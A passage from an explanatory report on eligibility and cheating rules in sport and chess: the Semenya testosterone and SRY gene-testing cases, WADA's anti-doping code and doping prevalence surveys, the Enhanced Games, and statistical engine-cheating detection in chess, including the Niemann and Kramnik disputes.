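The IAAF now had a study in which Bermon and a colleague compared hormone levels with results at two world championships. They reported a 2.0% gap between women in the top third for testosterone and women in the bottom third. Roger Pielke, an expert for Semenya, checked part of the data and found athletes counted twice, times that matched no athlete in the race, and results from runners disqualified for doping. Bermon's team acknowledged some errors in a new analysis, which cut the gap to 1.6%. In 2021 the *British Journal of Sports Medicine* also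 published a correction to the original paper, in which Bermon and his colleague called the work exploratory and said it showed an association, not a cause. Bermon had already conceded this at the hearing, so an earlier correction would probably not have changed the outcome. The 1.6% gap also did not measure the advantage in dispute, because it compared elite women with one another, and most of them have ordinary female hormone levels.

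The majority also had evidence from a randomised trial of 48 women, in which ten weeks of testosterone cream raised the average testosterone level from 0.9 to 4.3 nmol/L and aerobic performance by 8.5%. The IAAF also calculated that XY athletes with a DSD made up 7 in 1,000 competitors in elite women's athletics, 140 times their rate of 1 in 20,000 in the general population. The trial is good evidence that testosterone improves women's performance, although a woman with a natural level of 4.3 nmol/L would have passed the IAAF's test. The population figures are harder to interpret because some women with complete androgen insensitivity, who have XY chromosomes but whose cells cannot respond to testosterone, also become elite athletes. The IAAF had been unable to explain this properly in Chand's case.

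Semenya's side pointed out that 1.6% was far below 10 to 12%, and that she won by only 1.03% on average. The majority answered that a man does not have to be elite to beat the best women, so a much smaller advantage could still make a race meaningless. Bermon told the panel that 1.6% would put an 800 m runner about nine metres ahead, but 1.6% of 800 m is nearly 13 metres.

This standard was easier to meet than the one the IAAF had failed to meet in 2015, but the IAAF had wanted an even easier one. Its argument, which resembled Pike's account of category advantage, was that letting in anyone who benefits from male levels of testosterone defeats the purpose of a women's category. The majority accepted this reasoning only if the benefit was large, which it found to be the case.

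The panel had the most difficulty with proportionality. Semenya had earlier taken contraceptive pills to stay under the old limit, and described weight gain, feverish symptoms and constant abdominal pain. The majority relied on doctors who said that other women on the pill had the same kinds of side effects. Even while she took the pills consistently, her testosterone ranged from 0.5 to 7.85 nmol/L. The higher readings were legal then but would have broken the new limit of 5, and an athlete would not see her results until days after each test. The panel had "grave concerns" about this, but the majority treated it as hypothetical because nobody had yet applied the rule. Her doctors had been aiming for 10, so a different dose might have kept her below 5, but no one knew whether it would.

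The IAAF's choice of events was also odd. Bermon's study had found evidence of an advantage in the hammer throw and pole vault, which the IAAF left out. The IAAF included the 1500 m and the mile, for which the panel called the evidence "sparse". The panel had said that a federation must prove a significant advantage in every discipline its rule covers. The majority still upheld the whole list, noting that it had no power to rewrite the list, and the panel suggested that the IAAF might wait before applying the rule to those two races.

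### What the Swiss and European courts decided

Athletes can appeal from CAS to Switzerland's Federal Supreme Court, but only on narrow grounds. In 2020 the court decided that the award in Semenya's case was not "incompatible with public policy".

Semenya then complained to the European Court of Human Rights. The court hears cases against states, so she brought hers against Switzerland rather than World Athletics. In July 2023, a first group of judges found that she had suffered discrimination. Switzerland asked for a rehearing by the 17-judge Grand Chamber, which issued a much narrower final judgment on 10 July 2025.

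The Grand Chamber held by 15 votes to 2 that Switzerland had violated Semenya's right to a fair hearing, according to the European Court of Human Rights' *Violation of international athlete's right to a fair hearing* (2025). Because federations require athletes to use CAS and the case concerned fundamental rights, the Swiss court had to examine it with particular rigour. The Swiss judges had not sufficiently pursued the doubts CAS had left open about whether athletes could stay under the testosterone limit, whether the rule should cover the 1500 m and the mile, and whether it would expose women's medical conditions.

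The Grand Chamber voted 13 to 4 to declare inadmissible Semenya's complaints that the testosterone rule was discriminatory and violated her private life, so it did not decide either question. The European Court of Human Rights' *Semenya v. Switzerland Q&A* (2025) explains that this was because she lives in South Africa, World Athletics is a Monaco association, and Switzerland had no part in writing or applying the rule. The judgment therefore left the rule in place and did not restore her right to race. Switzerland had to pay her €80,000 in costs.

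The Associated Press' *Olympic champion runner Semenya ends landmark legal fight against sex eligibility rules* (2025) reported in October that Semenya's lawyers could have gone back to the Swiss court but said they would not. By then World Athletics had changed its test.

### From hormones back to genes

In 2023 World Athletics cut the testosterone limit to 2.5 nmol/L, extended it to every event, and barred transgender women who had gone through male puberty. A working group still found the rules too loose, according to The Star's *Athletics-World Athletics mandates gene test for female category eligibility* (2025). Since 1 September 2025, women must take a one-time test for the SRY gene before entering a world ranking competition, according to Fox Mandal's *Gene Test Now Mandatory Under World Athletics Eligibility Rules*. Athletes may compete if they lack the gene or have complete androgen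 insensitivity. Others with the gene can no longer become eligible by lowering their testosterone, except under some transitional provisions.

In March 2026, the International Olympic Committee (IOC) adopted screening for the SRY gene in every women's event, beginning with the 2028 Games in Los Angeles. Its policy restricts these events to "biological females", which excludes transgender women. It was unclear whether any were competing at Olympic level (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). The policy uses the gene to determine eligibility "in the first instance" (International Olympic Committee, 2026), which leaves room for further inquiry after a positive result. The women's tennis tour announced the same test in July, according to Reuters' *WTA to mandate genetic gender test* (2026).

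Olympic organisers had already screened for SRY at the 1996 Games in Atlanta, where they found it in eight of 3,387 women, or about 1 in 423, as Elsas and colleagues reported in *Gender verification of female athletes* (2000). Seven had complete or partial androgen insensitivity. The eighth had a different DSD, and surgeons had already removed her testes. The organisers cleared all eight to compete. The IOC dropped routine screening before the next Summer Games. Axios' *Olympics bans transgender women from female category* (2026) attributes the decision partly to distress among athletes who learned unexpected things about their bodies.

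World Athletics now tests for the same gene, but it would turn some of those eight women away because its exemption covers only complete androgen insensitivity.

### A bright line and its errors

Chand's case is a good argument for testing everyone. People singled her out because of how she looked, and doctors then examined her body. A cheek swab that every woman takes once singles out nobody and is much less intrusive than a gynaecological examination. The result never changes, so an athlete does not have to take drugs to lower her testosterone or worry that it will rise before a final. No doctor has to grade how masculine her body is. The IOC considers the test the most accurate and least intrusive method available, according to Ministry of Sport's *IOC Announces New Sex-Based Eligibility Policy for LA28 Olympics*.

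Supporters also stress the harm to other athletes when someone is wrongly included. The IOC's president, Kirsty Coventry, said in a video statement that "even the smallest margins" can decide an Olympic event (Michigan Public, 2026). A woman who finishes fourth behind someone who should not have been in the race loses a medal, and the organisers cannot rerun the final for her.

The first objection to the SRY test is that having the gene does not prove a performance advantage. DW reported that the IOC calls SRY "highly accurate evidence" of male sex development, but all eight women in Atlanta had the gene and the organisers found no reason to exclude any of them. The test may also let too many people in. It passes a woman with XX chromosomes and an adrenal disorder that raises her testosterone, although an IAAF expert in Semenya's case cited data showing that the hormone raises haemoglobin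 in such women. Passing her is a mistake if the category exists to exclude the effects of high testosterone, but not if it exists to exclude male development.

Wrongly excluding a woman harms her more than wrongly including her would harm any one rival, because she can lose her career, while each rival who finishes behind her loses one place. She could enter men's races, but Semenya's times were 9 to 14% slower than comparable men's. The test may also reveal a condition she never knew she had, and when she stops appearing at international events, people who follow the sport can guess why. CAS expected this kind of exposure even under the testosterone rule, but it also noted that ordinary doping tests measure testosterone and would sometimes lead to the same discovery.

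Medical opinion is moving against the policy in some places. interACT's *Medical consensus builds against "sex testing" in sports* (2026) reported in November that the American College of Medical Genetics and Genomics now opposes such testing. interACT campaigns for intersex young people, so it is not neutral, but the College is a professional body of geneticists. Silva's *Ministra da França é contra testes genéticos em atletas do sexo feminino* (2026) reported that a French minister publicly opposed the gene tests the same month.

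An athlete who challenged the IOC could rely on Semenya's case, even though Semenya lost it. The CAS panel in that case required proof of a significant advantage in each discipline, and the IOC's rule covers every women's event on the programme, including archery and shooting. An archer with the gene could ask the IOC for figures showing such an advantage in archery. The IOC might reply that it is enforcing a boundary between the sexes, which does not require separate figures for each sport. CAS would then have to decide whether its requirement of proof for each discipline applies to a gene test as well as to a hormone limit.

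## Anti-doping: banned lists, exemptions and the price of testing

An athlete who fails a drug test, unlike one who fails a gene test, is suspected of cheating, and can lose medals and be banned for up to four years. The World Anti-Doping Agency (WADA), a Swiss foundation funded jointly by governments and the Olympic movement, writes the drug rules for most international sport. Its problem resembles that of a programming contest that bans chatbots. Competitors usually get the forbidden help in private, and officials see only the performance, which rarely reveals the cheating.

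### Choosing what to ban

WADA's *2027 World Anti-Doping Code* (2026), which takes effect on 1 January 2027, gives three criteria for putting a substance or method on the banned list:

1. It improves performance, or could.
2. It endangers the athlete's health, or could.
3. Using it violates the spirit of sport.

WADA can ban anything that meets two of its three criteria, and it also bans substances that hide the use of others. A drug can therefore be on the list even if it doesn't make anyone faster. Caffeine helps endurance athletes but is legal.

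The third criterion, the spirit of sport, is the loosest, because the Code describes it through values such as courage, honesty, and fun and joy, which no laboratory can measure. WADA's decision to list a substance is also final, so an athlete cannot escape a ban by showing that the drug does not improve performance, whereas Dutee Chand could challenge the testosterone rule on much the same ground. The difference is defensible, since nearly every athlete can avoid a listed drug and none can avoid her own hormones. But because listings are final, only WADA can correct a bad one, when it revises the list each year.

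### Strict liability and the standard of proof

Athletes are responsible for any banned substance a laboratory finds in their samples. Under this rule, called *strict liability*, the agency bringing the case does not have to show that they took the substance on purpose or even knew about it. Intention and carelessness affect the length of the ban, but not whether there was a violation. The rule is harsh, but a gentler one would be hard to enforce because a laboratory can find a steroid in urine but cannot tell how it got there. Almost everyone who tested positive would say it was an accident.

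For most banned substances, any quantity that a laboratory reports is a violation. Some have a decision limit, and a result counts only if the concentration is above it. For certain others, WADA can tell laboratories not to report traces below a minimum level. It has been working on these levels for known contaminants, such as the growth promoters that farmers in some countries give to livestock. An athlete cannot use this minimum as a defence by arguing that the true concentration was slightly below it.

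The anti-doping agency must prove a violation to the "comfortable satisfaction" of the hearing panel. This standard is higher than the balance of probabilities, which applied in the case about Blake Leeper's blades, and lower than proof beyond reasonable doubt. WADA compares it to the standard most countries use for professional misconduct. When the Code requires athletes to prove something, they usually need only show that it is more likely than not.

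Anti-doping rules presume that accredited laboratories followed the proper procedure. An athlete can rebut this presumption by proving a lapse that could reasonably have caused the positive result, and the agency must then prove that the lapse did not cause it. Dividing the burden of proof this way is sensible because an athlete can find a gap in the paperwork but can hardly rerun the laboratory's analysis.

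An agency can also prove doping without finding a drug. The Athlete Biological Passport records an athlete's blood or urine values over time, and a suspicious change can be evidence of doping after the drug has gone. The athlete is compared with their own earlier samples, which are real measurements, unlike the hypothetical runner in Leeper's case. But altitude and other factors also change the blood. Sagoe, Cruyff and colleagues (2026), in *Doping Prevalence in Sport from Indirect Estimation Models*, describe the passport as highly sensitive to such influences and note that it is used mainly in endurance sports. Chess officials look for cheating in the moves themselves.

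### When an athlete needs a banned drug

Athletes can apply for a therapeutic use exemption if the best treatment for their illness is on the banned list. Under WADA's separate standard for exemptions, the athlete must have a diagnosed condition that calls for the drug and no reasonable permitted alternative. The treatment must also be unlikely to improve performance beyond a return to normal health.

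That last condition compares the athlete with the same athlete without the medical problem, which is nearly the comparison the Leeper panel used. It is usually easier to make for a medicine than for a running blade, because many patients were healthy once and doctors know what normal values look like. Testosterone is an exception because normal levels in men vary widely. A doctor could raise a patient's level from the bottom of the normal range to the top, call the result normal, and still make him stronger. Richard McLaren, who investigated Russia's state doping programme, has said that the exemption system is open to abuse.

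International athletes apply to their federation for an exemption, and others apply to their national agency. WADA can review and reverse the decisions. If nobody decides within a reasonable time, the athlete can treat this as a refusal and appeal. That rule would have helped Leeper. Examination boards face a related question when a disabled candidate asks to use AI.

Until now, an athlete who had a medical need but forgot to apply for an exemption could face the same penalties as someone with no excuse. WADA's *2027 World Anti-Doping Code and International Standards Implementation Guide* describes a new fixed two-month ban for athletes who met the medical criteria when they took the drug but do not qualify for a retrospective exemption. They do not have to show that no permitted alternative existed.

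### Contaminated burritos and massages

Strict liability is hardest on people who unknowingly swallowed or absorbed a banned substance. According to Stanford Law School's *Analyzing Doping, Enhanced Sport, and Enterprise Responsibility*, the runner Shelby Houlihan tested positive for nandrolone, an anabolic steroid, and argued that a pork burrito could have caused the result. The Court of Arbitration for Sport (CAS) banned her for four years in 2021.

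The tennis player Jannik Sinner fared much better after testing positive twice in March 2024 for traces of clostebol, another anabolic steroid. A tribunal accepted that his physiotherapist had treated a cut finger with a spray containing the drug and then massaged him, and found Sinner blameless. WADA appealed, asking for a ban of at least a year, but in February 2025 it agreed to a three-month ban. An athlete's penalty depends heavily on whether they can trace the source of the drug, which takes luck and often money.

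The new Code makes this less a matter of luck. The old one allowed anything from a reprimand to a two-year ban if the athlete could trace the drug to a contaminated product. From 2027 the same range covers other contaminated sources, including contact with another person or with things that person has handled. An athlete who cannot find the source may get two years instead of four if reliable scientific evidence shows that the result does not fit deliberate use. WADA accepts that contamination is a real problem, but says that many athletes who doped blame it when caught. The changes therefore reduce the penalty but keep strict liability.

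Another change follows from the case of 23 Chinese swimmers who tested positive in 2021. China's anti-doping agency blamed contaminated food and closed their cases. An agency that wants to drop a case like this must now notify the athlete and ask an independent expert for a written opinion. It may reject the advice, but if the Court of Arbitration for Sport later finds a violation, the agency must pay the costs of whoever appealed.

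### What testing costs

Laboratories analyse several hundred thousand samples a year, and 1 to 2% test positive (Ulrich, Pope and colleagues, 2018, *Doping in Two Elite Athletics Competitions Assessed by Randomized-Response Surveys*). WADA's own budget is roughly $50 million a year, which excludes most of the testing because national agencies and federations pay for the samples they order.

Anti-doping testing reduces athletes' privacy, because testers arrive unannounced and need to know where to find them. In the United States, athletes in the highest-risk group must specify a daily one-hour window, year-round, when they will be available for testing, according to *Doping Prevalence among U.S. Elite Athletes Subject to Drug Testing*. Three missed tests or filing failures in twelve months count as a violation. The usual penalty is a two-year ban, which a panel can reduce to one year, so an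 athlete can lose a season without ever testing positive.

WADA also plans to keep this location data for ten years because investigators increasingly use it. It consulted more than 600 athletes and athlete commissions; 32% of respondents had concerns about the ten-year period and 43% had none, and WADA kept it. Programmers would object more strongly if a contest organiser asked them to record their screens all year, and most contests have far less prize money at stake to justify such a request.

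### How many athletes dope

A positive test shows what was in one athlete's body on the day of the test. In 2011, WADA invited researchers to design an anonymous survey to find out how many athletes dope. Rolf Ulrich of the University of Tübingen and his colleagues questioned 2,167 athletes at that year's World Championships in Athletics in South Korea and the Pan-Arab Games in Qatar.

Each athlete thought of someone whose date of birth they knew. If the birthday fell between the 1st and 10th of a month, they answered whether that person was born in the first half of the year. Otherwise they answered whether they had knowingly doped in the past 12 months. Only the athlete knew which question they were answering, so a "yes" incriminated nobody. About a third of birthdays fall in the first ten days of a month and about half fall between January and June, which gives:

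share answering yes ≈ (1/3 × 1/2) + (2/3 × share who doped)

If nobody had doped, about 17% would have said yes. Based on the answers, an estimated 43.6% of athletes at the World Championships had doped, which corresponds to about 46% saying yes. The estimate for the Pan-Arab Games was 57.1%. After allowing for the ways athletes might have ignored the instructions, Ulrich's team concluded that the true figures were at least 30% and 45%. The University of Tübingen reported that only 0.5% of tests at the World Championships and 3.6% at the Pan-Arab Games were positive.

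The researchers had also tried a method in which athletes read five statements, four about birthdays and one about doping, and reported only how many were true. Petróczi, Cruyff and colleagues (2022), in *Hidden figures*, used these answers to estimate doping at 21.2% at the World Championships and 10.6% at the Pan-Arab Games. They also estimated that 32% of the World Championships respondents had not followed the instructions. Careless answers also affect Ulrich's survey, where random answers push the estimate towards 50%. They could have inflated the 43.6% estimate, but they cannot explain the 57.1%, which they would have lowered.

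Ulrich, Cléret and colleagues (2023), in *Assessing the Prevalence of Doping Among Elite Athletes*, replied that the rival method must be undercounting. It gave a rate of dietary supplement use of only 8.6% among athletes at the Pan-Arab Games, when other studies find about 70%. They attributed the undercount to memory, because athletes had to keep a running total in their heads. Once they allowed for forgotten statements, the same answers gave doping rates of at least 36.7% and 39.9%.

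This reply is persuasive about supplements but does not settle the matter. The new model fitted the World Championships answers less well than Petróczi's did, though it fitted the Pan-Arab data better. Petróczi and colleagues also describe a study by James and colleagues in which both methods put the use of hormone-boosting supplements at about 60%, but gave 12.8% and 55.4% for doping. Poor counting alone would not make the two methods agree on supplements and differ so widely on doping.

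The latest overall estimate is lower than Ulrich's. Sagoe and colleagues, who include Petróczi, pooled 34 studies that used indirect questions and put past-year doping at 14.1% among competitive athletes in surveys covering several sports. Many of those athletes competed well below world level, so the rate at a world championship could still be higher. Sports authorities punish only 0.6 to 0.7% of tested athletes a year, including some who doped by accident, so even the lower estimate implies that roughly twenty athletes dope for every one punished.

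According to Play the Game's *Study shows at least 30% doping prevalence in 2011 athletic championships*, the Athletics Integrity Unit said it had no doubt that doping was significantly more common than positive tests suggest.

### Letting athletes dope in the open

If testing catches so few people, sport could stop forbidding drugs in some events. Stanford Law School's essay argues that forbidding only the chemical risks looks paternalistic when spectators already watch people fight in cages and climb cliffs without ropes, at the risk of their lives. It also points out that bodybuilding has separate natural and enhanced contests, and cites Kayser, Mauron and Miah, who argued in 2007 that doping under medical supervision might be ethically preferable to doping in secret.

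The Enhanced Games put the idea into practice in Las Vegas on 24 May 2026, with swimming, sprinting and weightlifting. The organisers said that 38 of the 42 entrants had doped under medical supervision for eight weeks (Muller, 2026, *Enhanced Games*). Winners got $250,000, with a $1 million bonus for beating a world record. Only the Greek swimmer Kristian Gkolomeev beat one, swimming the 50 m freestyle in 20.81 seconds, 0.07 seconds faster than the official record, in a type of suit that the Olympics had long banned.

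Fred Kerley won the 100 m at the Enhanced Games in 9.97 seconds, much slower than his best of 9.76. He was one of three winners who said they were drug-free, according to Irish Examiner's *'Enhanced Games' sees just one world record broken* (2026). The organisers counted only four entrants who had not doped.

This is embarrassing for the organisers, who had predicted several records, but it is weak evidence that the drugs do nothing. The clean winners may have been better athletes to begin with, and nobody measured how fast the others would have been without eight weeks of steroids. Gkolomeev's result is also weak evidence about the drugs, since his suit alone might account for 0.07 seconds. Bangor University's *The Enhanced Games set out to transform sport* (2026) draws the more modest conclusion that spectators get a less credible version of the Olympics if results barely improve at an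 event that was supposed to show human performance without limits.

The medical objection is more serious. Health experts warned that some of the substances could shorten lives or kill. The organisers replied that US regulators had approved all of them, but approval for treating patients does not show that a drug is safe for healthy people trying to break records. The parent company also sells many of the substances to the public, so it profits if the athletes look well. The Stanford essay proposes requiring organisers to pay for medical monitoring, insurance and compensation, which would at least give them a reason to be careful.

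Clean events would also need as much testing after an enhanced category was created, because some athletes would still prefer an Olympic medal and would dope secretly to win one. AtCoder's planned With AI Division raises no comparable health concern, but someone will still have to check for AI use in the Human Only Division.

### Rules that depend on trust

In *Trust, Competition, and Preventive Justice*, John William Devine (2025) argues that sport has wrongly relied on penalties to enforce trust-based rules, which people can break with little risk of detection. These include rules against doping, match-fixing, lying about one's age and misusing toilet breaks in tennis. Penalties work well against handball in football because the referee can see it, but they cannot secure obedience to a trust-based rule when cheating is advantageous. Results are then meaningful only if the competitors are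 trustworthy.

Devine argues that punishment for doping is based on past guilt when it should be based on future risk. He imagines a doper who serves a four-year ban, keeps the same coaches and doctors, and announces just before returning that he will now use an undetectable drug. The Code would let him compete. Another athlete who had apologised, left her suppliers and learned the rules would still be barred if she had two years of her ban left. A third athlete may return from a full ban with muscle that regrows more easily because of the steroids.

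Devine would instead exclude anyone with a confirmed violation until they persuade an independent panel, similar to a parole board, that they are now a low risk. They might show that they had changed coaches, taken a course or learned to check whether a medicine is allowed. He answers the objection that this punishes people for things they have not done by comparing it to quarantine, which restricts people because they pose a danger, not because they are to blame.

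The proposal has practical weaknesses. A cheat can fake reform by apologising, taking a course and hiring a new coach, and a panel will find insincerity about as hard to detect as testers find drugs. An innocent athlete too poor to check her medicines could be kept out longer than under the present rules. A deliberate cheat might be back within weeks, which would weaken whatever deterrent there is. Devine considers adding a minimum punishment for this reason, though he points out it would keep out some athletes who had become trustworthy. The proposal also applies only to people who have been caught, and he cites a former head of WADA who thought many of those were merely "dopey dopers".

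Devine suggests that his argument may extend to student assessment. Prevention could be milder there than in sport. A university that catches a student handing in a chatbot's essay could make the student sit supervised examinations from then on, which removes the opportunity to cheat without judging the student's character.

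## Chess: computer entrants and the statistical detection of hidden help

A chess engine is a program that evaluates positions and recommends moves. Engines were novelties in the 1960s, and now one running on a phone can beat the world champion. Chess organisers therefore had to decide whether programs could enter, and later find out which human entrants were secretly copying one, long before most other contest organisers faced either problem.

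### Programs in human tournaments

In January 1967 Mac Hack, a program by Richard Greenblatt of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, played in an amateur tournament in Massachusetts, losing four games and drawing one. The organisers had little reason to turn it away. Programmers could only learn how strong their programs were by testing them against rated human players, and those players got to face an unusual opponent and usually won.

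Ten years later a program from Northwestern University won the Minnesota Open. In 1988 Deep Thought, built at Carnegie Mellon University, tied for first place with the English grandmaster Tony Miles in a strong Californian tournament. Machines could not win prize money there, so Miles took the whole first prize. American organisers also let players ask not to face a computer. This respected players' wishes but made the results less reliable, because a program's score depended on who was willing to play it.

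Strong programs soon became cheap. In the mid-1990s Fritz 3, which cost less than 200 marks and ran on an ordinary PC, scored 50% in a grandmaster tournament in Bonn, a performance that would have put it among Germany's top 50 players. Deep Thought, which had cost millions of dollars, had done worse in Hannover in 1991. Admitting one experimental machine does little harm, but by the mid-1990s anyone could buy a master-strength program in a shop and seek to enter it.

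The Dutch federation nevertheless let a version of Fritz into its national championship in 2000. Money was one attraction, as ChessBase, the German company that sold Fritz, helped raise the prize fund from 16,000 to 40,000 guilders, according to the Max Euwe Centrum (2020), a chess centre in Amsterdam. A press announcement in the *Computer Chess Club Archives* also lists ChessBase among the sponsors.

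The players disliked having Fritz in the championship. Manuel Bosboom resigned against it after four moves, and Paul van der Sterren refused to play it at all. The Max Euwe Centrum reports that Loek van Wely, who won the title, minded less than the others but still thought "it would have been awful if Fritz had become champion". A national championship is supposed to find the country's best player, and nobody wanted that to be a program. Fear of losing does not fully explain the players' dislike, since Fritz's programmer, Frans Morsch, later told the Dutch magazine Computable that Van Wely had beaten it very easily because of its positional weaknesses.

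Fritz scored 7 points out of 11, and two of its five wins presumably came from the protests. The protests also affected the ranking of the humans, because a player who refused to face Fritz gave up a point that his rivals could still win. When some entrants refuse to play another, the final standings depend partly on who was willing to protest.

Programs already had their own events. The 20th Dutch Open Computer Chess Championship, described in Chessprogramming wiki's *DOCCC 2000*, took place in Leiden five months after the human one. At the world championship for microcomputers in London that August, Shredder scored 7 out of 9 and Fritz 6.5, according to Game-AI Forum's *17th World Microcomputer Chess Championship*. Programmers could compare their work there without putting any human's title or income at risk. Deep Blue, IBM's program, had also weakened the scientific reason for mixed tournaments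 by beating the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, and invitations to programs became rare.

### Human and engine as a team

Kasparov tried another arrangement in León, Spain, in 1998, when he and Veselin Topalov each consulted a computer during their games. He hoped that combining human planning with machine calculation would produce better chess than either could alone. The match ended 3–3, although he had beaten Topalov 4–0 without computers a month earlier. The engines had largely cancelled his tactical advantage, so the assisted match was weaker evidence of which man played better.

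In 2005 an online "freestyle" tournament allowed any combination of people and machines. Two American amateurs with three ordinary computers finished ahead of grandmasters who also had engines. They were good at comparing the engines' advice and deciding which positions needed longer analysis. This skill was useful only while engines made mistakes a person could catch. Correspondence chess, in which a game can last for months, now permits engines, and its leading players draw almost every game. Organisers of any contest for humans with AI help may eventually have the same trouble telling stronger entrants from weaker ones.

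### How Regan's test works

In ordinary chess, getting help from an engine is cheating, whether through a device or an accomplice. The moves themselves can be evidence of it. Kenneth Regan, a computer scientist at the University at Buffalo and an international master, developed the best-known test. Regan (2025), in *Prof. Regan’s statistical system explained*, says that FIDE, the International Chess Federation, recognises two stages of testing, a "screening" and a "full test". FIDE's rules do not require the use of his formulas in either stage.

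The full test starts with the positions a player faced, leaving out the memorised opening moves and positions in which one side is already winning easily. An engine evaluates the possible moves in each. A statistical model, fitted to a large number of games by players of every strength, then estimates how likely an honest player with the same rating would be to choose the engine's favourite. If there is one obvious recapture, the chance might be 95%. If five moves are about equally good, it might be 25%. Adding up these chances gives the expected number of matches, and the gap between that and the real number becomes a z-score:

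z = (actual matches − expected matches) ÷ standard deviation

The standard deviation measures how much the number of matches normally varies by luck. Suppose a player made 300 relevant moves and the model gave each a 55% chance of matching the engine's first choice. The expected number of matches is 165 and the standard deviation is √(300 × 0.55 × 0.45), or about 8.6. A player who matched 191 times would have a z-score of 3, which an honest player reaches in about one of 740 such samples. Regan also examines how serious the player's mistakes were, since someone can avoid the engine's first choice and still play suspiciously well.

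Statistical detection compares a player with an imaginary honest player who has the same rating and faces the same positions. That player's performance is much easier to estimate than that of an imaginary Blake Leeper with biological legs, because thousands of real people have that rating. But the rating may be out of date. A teenager who has trained for a year but played few rated games will look too good for their rating, so an analyst has to allow for recent improvement.

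Screening is quicker and covers far more players. Regan reports its results on a scale where a score above 60 may justify looking further into a complaint, and an honest player has a one-in-30,000 chance of scoring above 70. About ten in 300,000 honest performances would therefore score above 70, so even a score that high is weaker evidence than it sounds. He also says that when players are suspected of cheating after beating several opponents rated 300 points above them, the screening report often shows that the opponents made more mistakes than usual while the player's own score was normal.

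A low z-score cannot rule out cheating, because a player can avoid a high one by getting help only rarely. For a grandmaster, advice on one critical move may decide a game without noticeably changing the match rate. Small amounts of cheating can be detected only over many games. If a player's match rate in the example above is five percentage points higher than expected, the z-score is 1.7 after 300 moves and 3.5 after 1,200.

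### Why the threshold has to be so high

Suppose an organiser tests 10,000 players, of whom 1% cheat. At a cut-off of z = 3, the test flags 0.135% of the 9,900 honest players, or about 13 people. If it also catches half of the 100 cheats, it flags about 63 players, and about one in five of them is honest.

The table extends the example to other cut-offs, on the assumption that the cheats' scores vary around 3 in the same way that honest players' scores vary around 0.

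| Cut-off | Honest players flagged | Cheats flagged, out of 100 | Share of flags that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 | 61 | 69 | 47% |
| 3 | 13 | 50 | 21% |
| 4 | 0.3 | 16 | 2% |
| 4.25 | 0.1 | 11 | 1% |
| 5 | 0.003 | 2 | 0.1% |

Raising the cut-off from 3 to 4 nearly eliminates the false positives but misses another 34 cheats. The share of flags that are wrong also depends heavily on how many players cheat. If only one player in 1,000 cheats, a cut-off of 3 flags five cheats and the same 13 or so honest players, so nearly three flags in four are wrong. Repeated testing adds more false positives. An organiser who checks all 10,000 players after each of 50 weekly events will flag honest players about 670 times at a cut-off of 3, and about 16 times at a cut-off of 4. The same arithmetic applies to software that flags essays as AI-written.

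FIDE's *FPL Regulations 2024* (2024) set a threshold score of 4.25 for online chess and 5.00 for in-person chess when there is no other evidence of cheating. By FIDE's figures, honest play produces a score that high about once in 100,000 times online and once in 3.5 million in person. Given how much cheating it observes, FIDE estimates that the odds against fair play at the online threshold are about 1,000 to 1. It considers this enough for "comfortable satisfaction", the standard of proof that anti-doping panels also use.

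Odds of 1,000 to 1 imply that roughly 1% of online players cheat, or more if the test misses some of them. For over-the-board chess, the same calculation gives about one player in 3,500. FIDE's higher threshold for over-the-board play makes sense because cheating is rarer in a supervised hall, so it takes stronger statistical evidence to reach the same odds. But the calculation is only as good as the estimated base rate, which is uncertain because nobody can count the cheats who are never caught.

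A z-score of 2.50 or more can support a case when there is other evidence, but the table suggests that it would be nearly worthless on its own. In a paper for its Council, FIDE (2024) lists video, the opinions of chess experts and circumstances at the event as evidence that can raise suspicion. Above the full threshold, no such evidence is necessary and cheating is presumed. This goes further than the rule on drugs in one respect, because a steroid in an athlete's urine must have come from somewhere, whereas an unlikely series of good moves may come only from good play and luck.

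Some people in chess think FIDE has taken too much power. In *Malcolm Pein on Unfair Play*, Pein (2025) attacked the authority of its Fair Play Commission, which is greater than that of the arbiters who run the tournaments. Physical evidence is less contentious. In October 2024, officials at a Spanish team tournament found a phone hidden in a toilet. In the resulting case, FIDE banned the grandmaster Kirill Shevchenko for three years, with the last year suspended, and revoked his grandmaster title.

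### Carlsen and Niemann

On 4 September 2022 Magnus Carlsen, then world champion, lost to Hans Niemann, a 19-year-old American, at the Sinquefield Cup in St. Louis. Carlsen left the tournament the next day. Niemann admitted to cheating in online games at ages 12 and 16 but said he had never cheated over the board. Later that month Carlsen said publicly that he believed Niemann had cheated more, and more recently, than he had admitted.

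Chess.com, the largest chess website, closed Niemann's account and, in October, published a 72-page report. It concluded that he had probably cheated in more than 100 online games, far more than he had publicly admitted. Some of the games were for prize money, and the latest was in 2020.

The report was much more cautious about over-the-board chess. Chess.com thought that Niemann's rating had risen unusually fast and that some of his results deserved investigation. But it had no direct evidence that he had cheated against Carlsen or in any other in-person game. Regan had checked about two years of Niemann's over-the-board games and found no sign of cheating.

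The online games are weaker evidence than Carlsen's supporters thought. Someone who has cheated before is more likely to cheat again than a grandmaster chosen at random, so an investigator could reasonably start with a higher probability that Niemann cheated, but would still need evidence about the game in St. Louis. Regan's result does not prove that Niemann played that game honestly either, because the test is weak at detecting help with only a move or two.

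Niemann sued Carlsen, Chess.com and others for at least $100 million, alleging defamation and an illegal agreement to shut him out of chess. In June 2023 a federal judge in Missouri dismissed the antitrust claims and declined to rule on the defamation claims, which Niemann could have taken to a state court. The parties settled in August, before any court had decided whether the accusations were defamatory. Chess.com let Niemann return and stood by its report. Carlsen acknowledged that there was no determinative evidence of cheating in their game and agreed to play him again.

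FIDE fined Carlsen €10,000 for leaving the tournament without a valid reason, but cleared him of making a reckless accusation. Niemann had meanwhile spent a year answering a suspicion that nobody had substantiated. He could not disprove it, because even a player who can show that a particular device was not his can hardly prove that he had none.

### Kramnik's public accusations

Vladimir Kramnik, a former world champion, began posting about online cheating in 2023. Many posts concerned Titled Tuesday, a weekly Chess.com tournament with very short games, which he called "Cheating Tuesdays". He named players, listed statistics he found suspicious and invited readers to draw their own conclusions. In May 2024 he published a list of twelve leading players under the label "Cheating Tuesdays". His most frequent targets included the American grandmaster Daniel Naroditsky and the Czech grandmaster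 David Navara. FIDE's Management Board and its Fair Play Commission both brought complaints against him. The FIDE Ethics & Disciplinary Commission's *Case no. 12/2025* (2026) sets out the evidence and the verdict of 3 July 2026.

The Fair Play Commission asked several experts, including Regan and David Smerdon, a grandmaster and economist, to examine Kramnik's statistics. Smerdon applied Kramnik's parameters to Chess.com's 50 best blitz players and found that their winning streaks were normal. Regan found no evidence of cheating in Naroditsky's Titled Tuesday games.

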